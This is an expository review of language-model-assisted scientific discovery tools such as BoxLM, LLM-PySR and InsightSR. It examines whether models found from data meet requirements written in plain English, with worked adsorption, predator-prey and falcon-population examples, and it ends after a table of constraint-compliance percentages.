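# Controlling Scientific-Discovery Tools with Natural-Language Instructions: What Works, What Fails and What Oversight Is Needed

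## What these tools do and how people controlled them before

Discovery tools are programs that search for a formula, a statistical model or a simulation to explain a set of data. Engineers and scientists have used them for decades, on problems from chemical plants to rainfall. Recent versions use a language model in the search and let the user add an instruction in ordinary English, such as to keep the result interpretable to an ecologist or never let the curve fall. The tool returns a model, usually with a number for how closely it matches the data. That number does not show whether the model has the property the user asked for.

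### From data to a model

When a gas meets a porous solid, some of its molecules stick to the surface, which chemists call adsorption. In a small example from chemistry, *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) uses 17 measurements of isobutane gas on silicalite, a porous form of silica, all at the same temperature. Each measurement pairs a pressure $p$ with a loading $q$, the amount of gas on the solid. The loading is 0.695 at the lowest pressure (0.07) and 1.632 at the highest (86.17). The user gives the tool these numbers, perhaps with a line describing them, and wants $q$ as a function of $p$.

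Ordinary regression starts from a fixed formula, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants. Symbolic regression searches over the formula as well. The user supplies building blocks, often just $+$, $-$, $\times$ and $\div$, and the program assembles them into candidates and fits each candidate's constants to the data. Many programs imitate evolution: they change an operator in one formula, swap pieces between two others, and breed from the candidates that score well. Cornelio and colleagues used mathematical optimisation instead. One of the formulas their software returned for isobutane was

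$$q = \frac{p+3}{0.584\,p+4.01}.$$

Other tools return a statistical model written as a short program, called a probabilistic program, that describes how the data could have arisen, including random noise. For example, an expert's model for the lengths of 27 dugongs (large marine mammals) sets length equal to $\alpha - \beta\gamma^{\text{age}}$ plus a random error. General-purpose software then works out which values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are plausible given the measurements. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) uses the dugongs as one test case for BoxLM, a tool in which a language model writes such programs.

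Every search needs a fit score to rank candidates. For formulas, this is usually a prediction error, such as the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured values. For probabilistic programs, it is often a predictive likelihood, which is higher when the program assigns more probability to data that wasn't used to fit it. Many tools also penalize longer candidates, because a long formula can fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern.

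Users guard against that by keeping back part of the data, called held-out data, and scoring the finished model on it. Extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the range of the measurements, is a harder test, and held-out data may not help with it at all. Every point in the isobutane set has a pressure of at least 0.07, so a low held-out error doesn't show how the formula behaves at pressures closer to zero.

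### Control by changing the search

Before language models, a user who wanted a certain kind of model had to change the search itself. The most thorough way was to build a language of permitted models by hand. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, did this for time series, in a system known as the Automatic Statistician. Its models are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the curve's values at two different times go together, and so whether the curve is smooth, repeats itself or follows a trend. The system has five basic kernels (noise, constant, linear, smooth and periodic) and a few rules for combining them: add, multiply, or switch from one to another at some date. It builds up models step by step and ranks them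 by the Bayesian Information Criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\log p(D \mid M) + k \log n,$$

where $p(D \mid M)$ is the probability of the data under the model, $k$ the number of kernel parameters and $n$ the number of data points. Lower is better, so each extra parameter has to earn its place.

Each kernel has a stock phrase attached, so the system can describe in English any model it finds. For four centuries of solar data, it reported a 10.8-year cycle and a flat stretch from 1643 to 1716, which matches a known lull in sunspots. *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (Kim and Teh, 2017) gives the length of the full report as 10 to 15 pages and notes that the underlying search predicts as well as kernels that experts chose by hand.

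The hand-built language guarantees that every candidate is mathematically valid and has a plain description. The designers built interpretability into the vocabulary, so nobody needs to ask for it. Lloyd and colleagues even removed one common kernel because it could mix a long-term trend and short-term variation in a single component, making that component hard to describe.

Li and colleagues point out that defining such a language takes significant modelling expertise, and that the experts picked models that combine conveniently over models that suit the problem. A closed vocabulary also reduced accuracy in one recent comparison. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) compared a search that could write new kernels with one that could only recombine existing ones. The open search did better in 11 of 12 paired runs, and its test error was about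 8% lower. But it needed special construction rules to keep its kernels valid. When language models wrote kernels without such rules, 22–58% of those that passed a first round of numerical checks failed when the researchers tried other input scales or dimensions.

The simplest way to control symbolic regression is to choose which operators it may use. A user who allows only $+$, $-$, $\times$ and $\div$ will never get a sine or a logarithm. This restriction takes little expertise and shrinks the search. Cornelio and colleagues count 1,153 formula skeletons of depth four with those operators, and 4,485 once they add the square root. But the list doesn't control how the operators are combined. Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System*, ran PySR, a symbolic regression library, on nitrogen adsorption data with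 the same four operators. An adsorption curve must pass through the origin, because there is no gas to adsorb at zero pressure. Only 2.2% of the formulas that PySR generated did so. A short list can also exclude a formula the user would want, such as the Freundlich equation $q = c_1 p^{c_2}$, a standard adsorption formula that needs a fitted exponent.

Dimensional rules require the units on both sides of an equation to match. In a search for the law of gravitation, $F = m_1/m_2 + m_2 r$ adds a pure number to a mass times a distance, so the tool can discard it without checking it against the data. The user has to supply the units of every variable and decide whether constants may have units too. Cornelio and colleagues note that if every term may include a constant with its own units, some choice of units will balance any formula, and the rule excludes essentially nothing.

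Shape constraints come closest to an instruction like "the curve must never fall". The user sets limits on a formula's output, slope or curvature over a stated range of inputs, so "never falls" becomes $\partial f/\partial x \ge 0$. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of checking this. An optimistic check tests a finite number of points and can miss a violation between them. A pessimistic check calculates bounds that hold over the whole range, so a formula that passes is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. The paper uses a pessimistic check based on interval arithmetic, which replaces each input by its range and works out the range of the result. These bounds are often too wide, so the search can reject formulas that satisfy the constraint. For example, if $x$ lies between 1 and 2, then $x - x$ is always zero, but interval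 arithmetic treats the two $x$'s as unrelated and returns a range from $-1$ to $1$.

Kronberger and colleagues tried the method on 42 problem instances. Without constraints, none of their algorithms found conforming formulas in every run, and on friction measurements many of the formulas gave extreme values outside the measured range. With constraints, the algorithms conformed most of the time and extrapolated better. The researchers had also hoped for better predictions on test data, but the predictions mostly got worse. Standard genetic programming had lower test error without the constraints on 27 of the 42 instances, and took about five times as long with them. The researchers leave the cause open. The method also needs someone who knows the right constraints, which for the measured friction and metal-forming data meant specialists in the field.

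Fox and colleagues used computer algebra to test each formula against the laws of thermodynamics. They found that discarding every formula that breaks a rule can stall the search, because good formulas often descend from bad ones. They switched to a penalty, which worsens an offending formula's score without removing it. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) takes a similar approach, minimising violations alongside error. However, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the resulting formulas obey the rules. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, it raised the share of PySR's nitrogen formulas that pass through the origin from 2.2% to only 10%. On the isobutane data, the share of formulas that never decrease should have risen but dropped from 68% to 58%. The checks also made the search about ten times slower.

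*Controllable Neural Symbolic Regression* (Bendinelli, Biggio and Kamienny, 2023) moved part of the control from the software to the input. They trained a neural network on 200 million artificial formulas, each accompanied by coded facts about its length, its symmetries, pieces it contains or lacks, and constants that appear in it. A user can then steer the output by stating such facts as hypotheses, without retraining the network. The user can state only the kinds of fact included in the training, and the network may still return a formula that does not match them.

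### What ordinary language adds

Plain English is appealing in practice because it needs no software changes. Sharlin and Josephson can compare it with an earlier method because both worked with Fox on the computer-algebra study, where adding three thermodynamic rules required development work across several layers of a symbolic regression package. In their later study, *In Context Learning and Reasoning for Symbolic Regression with Large Language Models* (2024), they put the same rules in three short lines of a prompt to the language model GPT-4o.

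Li and colleagues also mention constraints that are "easy to express in natural language but hard to formalize", such as that ecologists should find a model plausible. In their dugong data, a growth curve that biologists commonly use for animals fits the lengths well, and so does a polynomial in the logarithm of age. A biologist would probably prefer the growth curve, but the fit score doesn't account for that preference.

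A requirement is hard if a model either meets it or breaks it, such as "the curve never falls", and soft if meeting it is a matter of degree or judgement, such as "an ecologist finds it plausible". Optimisation researchers use "soft constraint" to mean a rule that they enforce with a penalty, and that rule can be hard in the sense used here, like passing through the origin. An instruction is the text meant to express a requirement, and it can be ambiguous. For example, "the curve must never fall" could apply to only the measured pressures or to all pressures, and a formula can satisfy one reading and break the other.

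### Fit and faithfulness

A model is faithful if it has the property the user asked for. Faithfulness is separate from how well the model fits the data, and also from whether the model is true, because users can ask for the wrong property. For example, one of Fox and colleagues' datasets covers nitrogen on a catalyst. The accepted theoretical formula for it rises to infinity as the gas nears the point of turning liquid, and is not monotonic beyond that point. A user who requires a curve that never falls at any pressure therefore rules out this formula, and a tool that follows the requirement will not return it.

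A formula can have fit, faithfulness, both or neither, and the isobutane data supply an example of each case. The requirement here is that loading is zero at zero pressure. Three of the formulas are built from the Langmuir term, $c_1 p/(c_2+p)$, which starts at zero, rises and levels off. In theory, one Langmuir term describes a surface with one kind of site where molecules can stick, and two terms describe a surface with two kinds. The errors are the ones Sharlin and Josephson report.

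| Formula | Mean squared error | Loading at zero pressure | Fit | Obeys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Langmuir terms | 0.0008 | 0 | Good | Yes |
| One Langmuir term plus a constant | 0.0012 | about 0.75 | Good | No |
| One Langmuir term | 0.0467 | 0 | Bad | Yes |
| Straight line with an intercept | 0.0342 | about 0.95 | Bad | No |

A ranking by error alone puts the straight line above the single Langmuir term, even though the line predicts gas on the solid at zero pressure and loading that grows without limit. This ranking is unlikely to mislead anyone, because both formulas have large errors and visibly miss the points on a plot.

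The Langmuir term plus a constant is the formula quoted earlier, $(p+3)/(0.584p+4.01)$, rearranged. At zero pressure, with no gas present, it predicts a loading of 0.75, nearly half the highest value in the data. Nobody took a measurement there, so holding back some of the measured points would not expose the fault. The formula's error is close to the best in the table, and its curve runs near the measured points. It is also shorter than the two-term formula (a complexity of 9 against 15 by Sharlin and Josephson's measure), so a search that rewards brevity may favor it.

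Penalties do not reliably remove such a formula either. On methane data, Fox and colleagues found that PySR produced a formula with an extra constant that broke the thermodynamic rules but fitted better than the correct formula. The penalty worsened the incorrect formula's score, but not enough to outweigh its better fit.

When a model breaks a hard requirement, the fault is easy to find if someone checks. They can set $p$ to zero and read the result, or have a program do this for every candidate. A soft requirement has no such test, so someone has to study the model and judge it. A user who wrote the requirement into the instruction and then sees an excellent fit has little reason to do that.

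## How a written requirement enters the search for a model

Steering a model search with a sentence of English goes back to BoxLM, the tool that Li and colleagues tested on the dugong data. It is named after Box's Loop, a routine statisticians have followed since the 1960s, in which they propose a model, fit it, look for where it goes wrong, revise it and start again. BoxLM uses language models to propose and criticise the statistical models, and ordinary statistical software to fit them.

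### One round of BoxLM

Each round begins with a prompt. It contains the data (as a plot, a table or both), a short description of what the columns mean, the best programs from the previous round, and written notes on what to try next. The user can add a starting program. Any requirement goes into the prompt too, as a sentence or two of English. The language model, which was GPT-4V in the original experiments, then writes several new programs. Li and colleagues write this step as

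$$z_i^t \sim q_{\mathrm{LM}}(\,\cdot \mid z_0, z_1, \dots, z_k, h^{t-1}, D).$$

Here $z_i^t$ is the $i$-th program proposed in round $t$, $z_0$ is the optional starting program, $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the best programs from the previous round, $h^{t-1}$ is the notes and $D$ is the data. The symbol $q_{\mathrm{LM}}$ stands for the language model, treated as a probability distribution over texts, and $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", so the same prompt can produce different programs. The user's requirement has no symbol because it is part of the wording around the other inputs.

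The full procedure, which the paper gives as Algorithm 1, runs as follows:

1. The language model writes $m$ programs.
2. Inference software fits each program to the data and computes its score.
3. The $k$ programs with the highest scores become the examples for the next prompt.
4. A second language model, the critic, reads the best programs, their scores and their predictions alongside the data, and writes new notes.
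5. The examples and notes go into the next prompt, and the loop repeats for $T$ rounds.

These searches are small. For real datasets such as the dugongs, Li and colleagues ran three rounds of eight programs and kept three examples each time. Between 22% and 30% of the programs got no score because the software couldn't fit them. The usual score is the expected log predictive density. The software estimates it from the probability the program would assign to each data point if it were fitted to all the others.

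The score therefore depends only on the program and the data. The instruction affects which programs the language model proposes, but not which of them BoxLM keeps. Suppose a user asks for an interpretable model, and nine of twelve proposals are interpretable while the other three are opaque but fit better. BoxLM keeps the three opaque ones. The next prompt then contains the original request along with three high-scoring programs that don't meet it. If all twelve proposals had been interpretable, the ones BoxLM kept would be too. An instruction can therefore work well without any support from the score, but it has to work at the proposal step in every round.

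The critic could make up for this, since it writes in words and could point out that a program is hard to read. But Li and colleagues list its inputs as programs, scores, predictions and data. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, reprints the critic's prompt from a later version of the tool. The prompt has a slot for expert context, but the critic's task is to work out whether the programs are "consistent with the actual data". *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a more recent system for modelling human behaviour with an even narrower critic, which must report only statistically significant mismatches between the model and the data. Such a critic makes the next round fit better, but nothing in its task leads it to report that the model has stopped being interpretable.

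### The predator-prey experiment

Li and colleagues tested a written requirement on a classic problem in ecology. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe two populations, prey $b$ and predators $c$ (rabbits and cats in the tool's code). The prey multiply by themselves, and the predators multiply by eating them. The researchers simulated data from a slightly altered version:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = \alpha b - \beta bc, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = -\gamma c + \delta b c^{0.95}.$$

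This version replaces the $c$ in the standard equations with $c^{0.95}$. The change is small, but it makes the swings in the two populations shrink over time, which the standard equations can't reproduce.

BoxLM then had to find a better model in three variants of the task. In the first, it started from the standard equations and their predictions. In the second, it started from a hybrid of the standard equations and a small neural network that adds a correction. The third used the same hybrid but required the result to be a hybrid model interpretable to an ecology expert, who had suggested a "Holling's type II response". In this standard description of predation, a predator's eating rate levels off as prey become more numerous, because the predator needs time to handle each animal it catches. The usual formula for the rate is $\beta b/(1+\psi b)$, where $\psi$ reflects the handling time.

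The paper prints one representative program for each variant. Written as equations, with $N$ for the output of a neural network, they are:

| Variant | Prey, $db/dt$ | Predators, $dc/dt$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard start | $\alpha b(1-b/\kappa) - \beta bc/(1+\psi b)$ | $-\gamma c + \delta bc - \epsilon c^2$ |
| Hybrid start, no requirement | $\alpha b - \beta bc + 0.02\,N_1(b,c)$ | $-\gamma c + \delta bc + 0.06\,N_2(b,c)$ |
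| Hybrid start, interpretable to an ecologist | $\alpha b - \beta bc/(1+N(b)\,b)$ | $-\gamma c + \delta bc/(1+N(b)\,b)$ |

When given the requirement, BoxLM produced a different kind of model. It moved the network into the handling time, which has a meaning in ecology, instead of leaving it as an added correction and adjusting its size, as it did without the requirement. One benefit is that if there are no rabbits, the final constrained model predicts that there will continue to be none, whereas the added correction in the unconstrained model can create some from nothing. The predators' gains also stay proportional to the prey's losses.

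But the "interpretable" model still contains a neural network. The researchers asked for this hybrid, but it limits how much an ecologist could read from the result. In Holling's formula, handling time is a single number. Here it is a learned function of prey density, $N(b)$. For any positive curve $g(b)$ describing how much each predator eats, setting $N(b) = \beta/g(b) - 1/b$ reproduces the curve exactly. So the equation implies only that how much a predator eats depends somehow on the number of prey. It doesn't guarantee that eating levels off. The printed code also doesn't keep $N$ positive, and a negative handling time has no meaning.

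The researchers also controlled the network independently of the instruction. For models that mix equations and networks, they fitted the ordinary constants first, froze them, and then trained the network. They explain that otherwise the network could dominate the dynamics.

Li and colleagues measured prediction error on later data, averaged over three runs. All three variants had lower error than the standard equations and two neural-network baselines. They don't report how many of the proposed programs followed the requirement. They base their claim that the result is interpretable on their own reading of the code, and no ecologist judged any of these models.

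It's also hard to tell which words in the instruction mattered. The instruction named a specific mechanism, which the model returned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of "interpretable to an ecology expert" from that of "Holling's type II response". The starting program may have mattered more than either. When BoxLM started from the standard equations, it added a limit on the prey population and a saturating eating rate without being asked for a model an ecology expert could interpret. The resulting program has no neural network and is arguably the easiest of the three to interpret.

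Finally, the mechanism in the "interpretable" model is wrong. The equations that generated the data have no handling time and no levelling off. They differ from the standard equations only in how growth depends on the number of predators, a number the network $N(b)$ doesn't take as an input. The model still predicted better than the baselines. A user who saw the low error alongside the expert's favourite mechanism would probably conclude, wrongly, that the data supported the mechanism.

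### When words pull the search away from the data

Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives cleaner evidence of how words affect the search, though it uses a description of the dataset rather than a requirement. The dataset contains 40 yearly counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura, from 1964 to 2003, and the population declined at first. To reduce the chance that the language model had seen the data in training, the researchers also generated artificial counts from a human expert's model. They ran BoxLM on the artificial counts twice, once with the description and once with the description removed and the columns renamed $x_0$ and $y$.

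BoxLM's best program scored $-179.06$ with the description and $-136.39$ without it (higher is better). The second score was close to the $-130.48$ of the expert model that had generated the data. The difference came from the type of curve each program used. When BoxLM had been told that the numbers were a bird population, it used a logistic growth curve, the textbook model for a population growing towards a limit. That curve can't fall and then recover, but the fourth-degree polynomial it used without the description can.

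BoxLM kept the growth curve through three rounds of revision, even though the score reflected the bad fit and the critic received both the predictions and the data. A repeat with a different way of storing the critic's notes gave the same pattern ($-177.15$ with the description and $-127.32$ without).

An explicit request for a biologically plausible model would presumably have the same effect, perhaps more strongly. A fourth-degree polynomial contains nothing an ecologist would recognise, such as a birth rate or a limit on numbers, and its predictions soon become extreme after the last year of data. The user might reasonably accept a somewhat worse fit to avoid these problems. But a growth curve that misses the decline is no use either, and its biological form might make the fault harder to notice.

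Descriptions can also help a lot. In the same set of experiments, BoxLM modelled death rates from heart surgery on babies at twelve hospitals. Without the labels, it looked for a relationship between two columns of numbers when it should have treated the hospitals as twelve related groups, and its score on the artificial data dropped from $-38.38$ to $-63.72$. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *LLM-SR*, whose tool of the same name has a language model write formulas with blanks for the constants. When they removed the description of an oscillating system from the prompt, the tool's accuracy fell considerably. So the effect of a description depends on whether the familiar model it suggests is the right one, and the user often can't know that in advance.

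Some evidence suggests that the rest of the prompt matters too. On the real peregrine counts, BoxLM scored $-164.69$ when it received the data and its own predictions as text, but $-143.45$ when it received them only as plots. The expert scored $-142.19$. These are single results from a 2023 language model, so they are weak evidence.

### Author, decider or controller

In BoxLM, the language model writes the candidates and the score determines which are selected. In other arrangements, the user's words can affect the search in different ways. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three of these arrangements for symbolic regression, all using GPT-5.1, in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*.

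A language model acting as an equation author writes formulas with blanks for the constants, and an optimiser fills in the numbers. A search controller chooses which variables and operators the search may use, how deep the formulas may go, and which combinations of variables to offer as ready-made inputs. PySR, a symbolic regression library, then searches for formulas within those limits, and fixed numerical rules determine which ones to keep. Xie and colleagues call their search controller LLM-PySR. A candidate decider uses the same kind of PySR search, but the language model makes the final decision on which formulas to keep.

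The tests of these roles used 74 equations from the AI-Feynman benchmark, a collection of physics formulas. They also included PySR with no language model and two tools that rely on a language model for most of the search, LLM-SR and the related DrSR. Accuracy is the share of test predictions within 10% of the true value. Error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the data.

| Role | Accuracy | Error | Tokens per equation |
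|---|---|---|---|
| Search controller (LLM-PySR) | 95.8% | 0.034 | 91,273 |
| Candidate decider | 95.2% | 0.030 | 102,527 |
| Equation author | 89.2% | 0.387 | 449,627 |
| No language model (PySR) | 92.2% | 0.104 | none |
| LLM-SR | 89.2% | 0.051 | 2,208,135 |
| DrSR | 66.5% | 0.169 | 2,835,147 |

The controller used about a fifth of the equation author's tokens and 4.1% of LLM-SR's, because a list of operators is much shorter than hundreds of formulas. The accuracy difference between the controller and the equation author also looks meaningful. The controller and the decider differ very little. The controller is 0.6 percentage points more accurate, but the decider has the lower average error. Xie and colleagues argue that the controller is more stable, and its error does vary less ($\pm 0.023$ against $\pm 0.135$). But those figures describe variation across the 74 equations, not across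 repeated runs of the same problem.

The benchmark has weaknesses too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that standard tests often use famous equations that language models have probably seen in training. Shojaee and colleagues found that LLM-SR reached low error on Feynman problems within 20 rounds, and they take this as a sign of recitation. Some problems in Xie and colleagues' version are also easier than they look. For the friction law $\mu N$, every method returned $\mu$ alone and got full accuracy, presumably because $N$ never varied in the data.

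Seven harder tasks separate the roles more clearly. The figures are again the share of predictions within 10%.

| Task | Controller | Decider | Author | PySR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction rate | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Interference of light | 98.8% | 100% | 87.8% | 83.1% |
| Quantum oscillator temperature | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Bacterial growth | 13.8% | 35.8% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
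| Oscillator 1 | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Oscillator 2 | 99.9% | 32.8% | 85.8% | 58.1% |
| Stress in a metal | 92.1% | 83.8% | 49.2% | 70.3% |

The equation author did well on familiar forms and badly on unusual ones, which fits the peregrine result. Xie and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't decide which equations survive, because they can't reliably distinguish candidates with slightly different errors. The main evidence is that the decider's performance collapsed on the second oscillator. But the decider beat the controller on four of the other six tasks, mostly by small margins but clearly on bacterial growth. The researchers treat the seven tasks as a stress test, not a statistical comparison.

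For a user with a requirement, there's a bigger problem. Every measure in this comparison concerns prediction, size or cost. Nobody gave the tools a requirement and checked whether the formulas met it. The controller's answer for the second oscillator shows why that matters. The true acceleration is

$$0.3\sin t - 0.5v^3 - xv - 5x\,e^{0.5x},$$

where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity. With its constants rounded, LLM-PySR's formula is

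$$0.3\sin t - v(x-\cos v) - v - 5x - 2.5\tan(x^2).$$

For small $x$ and $v$, the formula and the true force nearly agree, since $v\cos v - v$ is close to $-0.5v^3$ and $\tan(x^2)$ is close to $x^2$. This is why the formula gets 99.9% of predictions right. But the tangent goes to infinity when $x$ reaches about 1.25, while the true force stays finite. A physicist who had asked for a plausible force law would be unlikely to accept this formula.

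LLM-PySR uses a language model to review each candidate and score its interpretability, but numerical measures limit the model's influence. The reviewer's prompt caps the overall score according to accuracy, so a formula with under 10% of validation predictions in range can't score above 0.45. Fixed rules then assign the final label, and a formula outside the numerically best group gets a negative label even if the reviewer rates it highly. Poor fit can therefore rule out a formula much more easily than poor interpretability can.

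Xie and colleagues' theoretical argument makes the same choice explicit. They bound how much worse a decider's formula will predict than the best formula in the full search space, roughly as

$$B + \sqrt{\frac{C + \Lambda + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \eta + \zeta.$$

$B$ is the loss from excluding good formulas when the language model narrows the search. The square root is the error from having only $n$ data points. It grows with the complexity $C$ of the formulas still allowed and with a penalty $\Lambda$ for having used the data to choose the restriction. $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and $\eta$ is the loss from stopping the search early. The last term, $\zeta$, which is absent from the controller's bound, is the gap between the formula the language model picks and the one with the best numerical score. The paper calls $\zeta$ selection noise, which is a fair name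 if the user only wants accurate predictions. But when the user wants a formula that an expert would find plausible, some of this gap comes from meeting that requirement, and a tool that removes $\zeta$ also removes the step at which a soft requirement could affect the choice.

The controller works very well for requirements that can be written as a choice of operators. If a user wants no trigonometric functions and the language model leaves them off the list, no candidate can contain one. This is the old method of restricting operators, with a language model filling in the settings, and it has the same limitation. A controller has no direct way to enforce "the curve must never fall" because that requirement can't be written as a choice of operators.

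### Which role newer tools use

In most recent tools, including LLM-SR, a language model writes candidate formulas and a numerical score determines which are favoured. LLM-SR's prompt describes the problem and tells the model to consider the physical meaning of the variables, but a formula's score is just its negative mean squared error. LLM-SR picks examples for later prompts at random, favouring higher scores and shorter programs, so brevity is the only quality besides fit to the data that it rewards directly.

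Some methods do not use a loop. In *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026), one of the methods sends a language model 30 data points and a single prompt, which says that the formula must be plausible, "not a fit of convenience". An optimiser then fits the constants. The requirement appears only in the prompt, and no later step tests whether the formula meets it. *SymbolicLM* (2026) describes a language model trained to write equations, with rewards for physical consistency. Those rewards could make the model better at physics in general, but the developers choose them long before a user writes a requirement.

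Work on probabilistic programs has followed BoxLM more closely. *RefineStat* (2025) uses a small language model and rewrites part of a program when the program fails standard statistical reliability checks. Those checks can show that the software fitted the program properly, but not whether the program is what the user wanted.

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent draws the line between words and numbers most sharply. The language model only proposes new models, and does so when the existing ones predict badly. Everything else is calculation. The tool weighs each model $m$ by

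$$p(m \mid D) \propto p(m)\,p(D \mid m),$$

where $p(D \mid m)$ measures how well the model accounts for the data and $p(m)$ is its weight before anyone looks at the data. A requirement would fit naturally into $p(m)$, as a lower starting weight for models that break it. By default, though, Murphy gives every model the same starting weight, and the only alternative in the paper is a penalty for extra parameters. The prompt for chemical reactions does ask the language model for "physically plausible positive" limits on each parameter. Because the model returns these as numbers, the fitting software can use them directly, so this is a rare case of a phrase in a prompt turning into something a program can enforce.

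*Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LangLaw, a search controller like LLM-PySR. In each round, the language model reads descriptions of the available variables, picks the ones that make physical sense, and sets the maximum depth and length of the PySR search. It drops variables that seem physically irrelevant even when they correlate with the target. The researchers estimate that this shrinks the search space by a factor of about 100,000.

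One of LangLaw's formulas predicts how strongly perovskites, a family of crystals, resist compression:

$$B_0 = 0.51\left(\frac{25.7 + n_A}{a_0} - EN_B\right) - \frac{EA_B}{IP_B} - 1.75.$$

The inputs include the spacing of the crystal lattice ($a_0$) and the electronegativity of one of its atoms ($EN_B$), or how strongly that atom attracts electrons. On ten materials unlike most of the training data, the formula's error was half that of the better of two neural networks, and Guan and colleagues offer a physical explanation for each term. But the bracket subtracts an electronegativity from a quantity measured per unit of length, which a strict rule about units would forbid. The language model chose sensible variables, but PySR could still combine them in ways that a physicist might object to.

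A few tools let the language model's opinion into the score itself. Ling, Cun and Chen (2026), in *InsightSR*, give it several jobs at once. It writes starting formulas, suggests new input variables, comments on the results, and rates each operator for physical plausibility. PySR then minimises

$$\text{mean squared error} + \lambda \sum_{o} (c_o + \omega_o),$$

where the sum runs over the operators in the formula, $c_o$ is the normal cost of an operator, and $\omega_o$ is the language model's adjustment. An operator that the model considers implausible costs more, and a recommended one gets a discount. If a user asked for a formula without sines, that wish could therefore reach the ranking of candidates, which it never does in BoxLM. It would arrive as a penalty, however, and a formula with a sine could still win if it fitted well enough. The adjustment also works one operator at a time,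 so it can't express a requirement about the shape of the whole curve. Ling and colleagues mention another 2026 method, by Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik, that goes further and adds the language model's evaluation of a formula to the quantity the search minimises.

InsightSR also shows how quickly accuracy has improved. When *LLM-SRBench* (2025) introduced 239 equation-finding tasks designed to make memorisation less useful, the best accuracy was 31%. On the 111 tasks that rearrange known physical laws into unfamiliar forms, InsightSR reaches 80%, up from a previous best of 50%. These scores measure how well a tool finds the right equation and give little information about how often the resulting models meet a requirement.

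Users can also step in during the search. *AutoStan* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a statistical program to improve its predictions. The user can pause the tool, ask for a plain-language explanation, and request specific changes, so someone who notices that the statistical model has become unreadable can say so before the search ends. When the user tells the tool to continue, it goes back to improving predictions.

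## How often the resulting models obey the requirement

Few researchers have counted how many of a discovery tool's models meet a written requirement. Sharlin and Josephson did so after putting three thermodynamic rules into a prompt for GPT-4o. They reused two datasets, nitrogen on mica and isobutane on silicalite, from the computer-algebra study by Fox and colleagues. Readers can therefore compare a written instruction with formal penalties on the same data.

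### Three requirements for an adsorption curve

The prompt gave each requirement as a short phrase followed by its mathematical form, with $x_1$ for pressure and $y$ for loading:

1. The curve passes through the origin: as $x_1 \to 0^+$, $y \to 0$.
2. Its initial slope is finite and positive: as $x_1 \to 0^+$, $0 < dy/dx_1 < \infty$.
3. It never falls: for all $x_1 > 0$, $dy/dx_1 \ge 0$.

Like the first requirement, the other two come from physics. At very low pressure, the slope depends only on how a single molecule interacts with the surface, which gives a finite positive number. And when there is only one gas, raising the pressure shouldn't drive it off the solid. (In a mixture it can, because the gases compete for space.)

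The Langmuir formula meets all three, as a short calculation shows. Take

$$f(p) = \frac{c_1 p}{c_2 + p}, \qquad c_1, c_2 > 0.$$

At $p = 0$ the numerator is zero and the denominator is $c_2$, so $f(0) = 0$ and the curve passes through the origin. The quotient rule gives the slope:

$$f'(p) = \frac{c_1(c_2+p) - c_1 p}{(c_2+p)^2} = \frac{c_1 c_2}{(c_2+p)^2}.$$

At zero pressure this equals $c_1/c_2$, which is finite and positive. At every higher pressure it is still positive, so the curve never falls.

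If we add a nonzero constant $k$ to get $g(p) = f(p) + k$, then $g(0) = k$ and the curve misses the origin. The slope doesn't change, since $g'(p) = f'(p)$, so the other two requirements still hold.

The calculation depends on the constants being positive. If $c_2$ were $-5$, the formula would divide by zero at a pressure of 5, and with a positive $c_1$ the curve would fall everywhere else. SciPy, a numerical library, fits the constants to minimise the error after GPT-4o has written the formula. GPT-4o can ensure that the curve passes through the origin by leaving out any free-standing constant, but whether the curve rises depends partly on the values SciPy fits.

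### What the instruction and the penalties changed

In each round, GPT-4o received the data, a line of context and the best earlier formulas with their errors, and proposed three new formulas. It could use only $+$, $-$, $\times$ and $\div$, to match the earlier study. Sharlin and Josephson calculated the share of all the formulas proposed in a run that met each requirement, then averaged the shares over five runs. They show GPT-4o's results in a bar chart and describe them in the text, but give no percentages. The instruction led GPT-4o to write theoretically consistent formulas more often. On both datasets, the share of formulas that passed through the origin improved most.

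Fox and colleagues do give percentages for formal penalties. They tested PySR and the Bayesian Machine Scientist (BMS). BMS searches by making small random changes to formulas, favouring those that are probable given the data and a starting weight. That weight is normally based on how often each operator appears in famous equations on Wikipedia. They replaced it with one that penalises long formulas and those that break the origin or slope requirement. They did not penalise BMS formulas for breaking the "never falls" requirement, but still counted how many met it.

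| Data and tool | Penalties | Through the origin | Initial slope | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, PySR | Off | 2.2% | 33% | 46% |
| Nitrogen, PySR | On | 10% | 41% | 59% |
| Nitrogen, BMS | Off | 37% | 67% | 0.46% |
| Nitrogen, BMS | On | 72% | 73% | 19% |
| Isobutane, PySR | Off | 3.4% | 65% | 68% |
| Isobutane, PySR | On | 5.5% | 56% | 58% |
| Isobutane, BMS | Off | 24% | 46% | 0.45% |
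| Isobutane, BMS | On | 36% | 36% | 1.3% |

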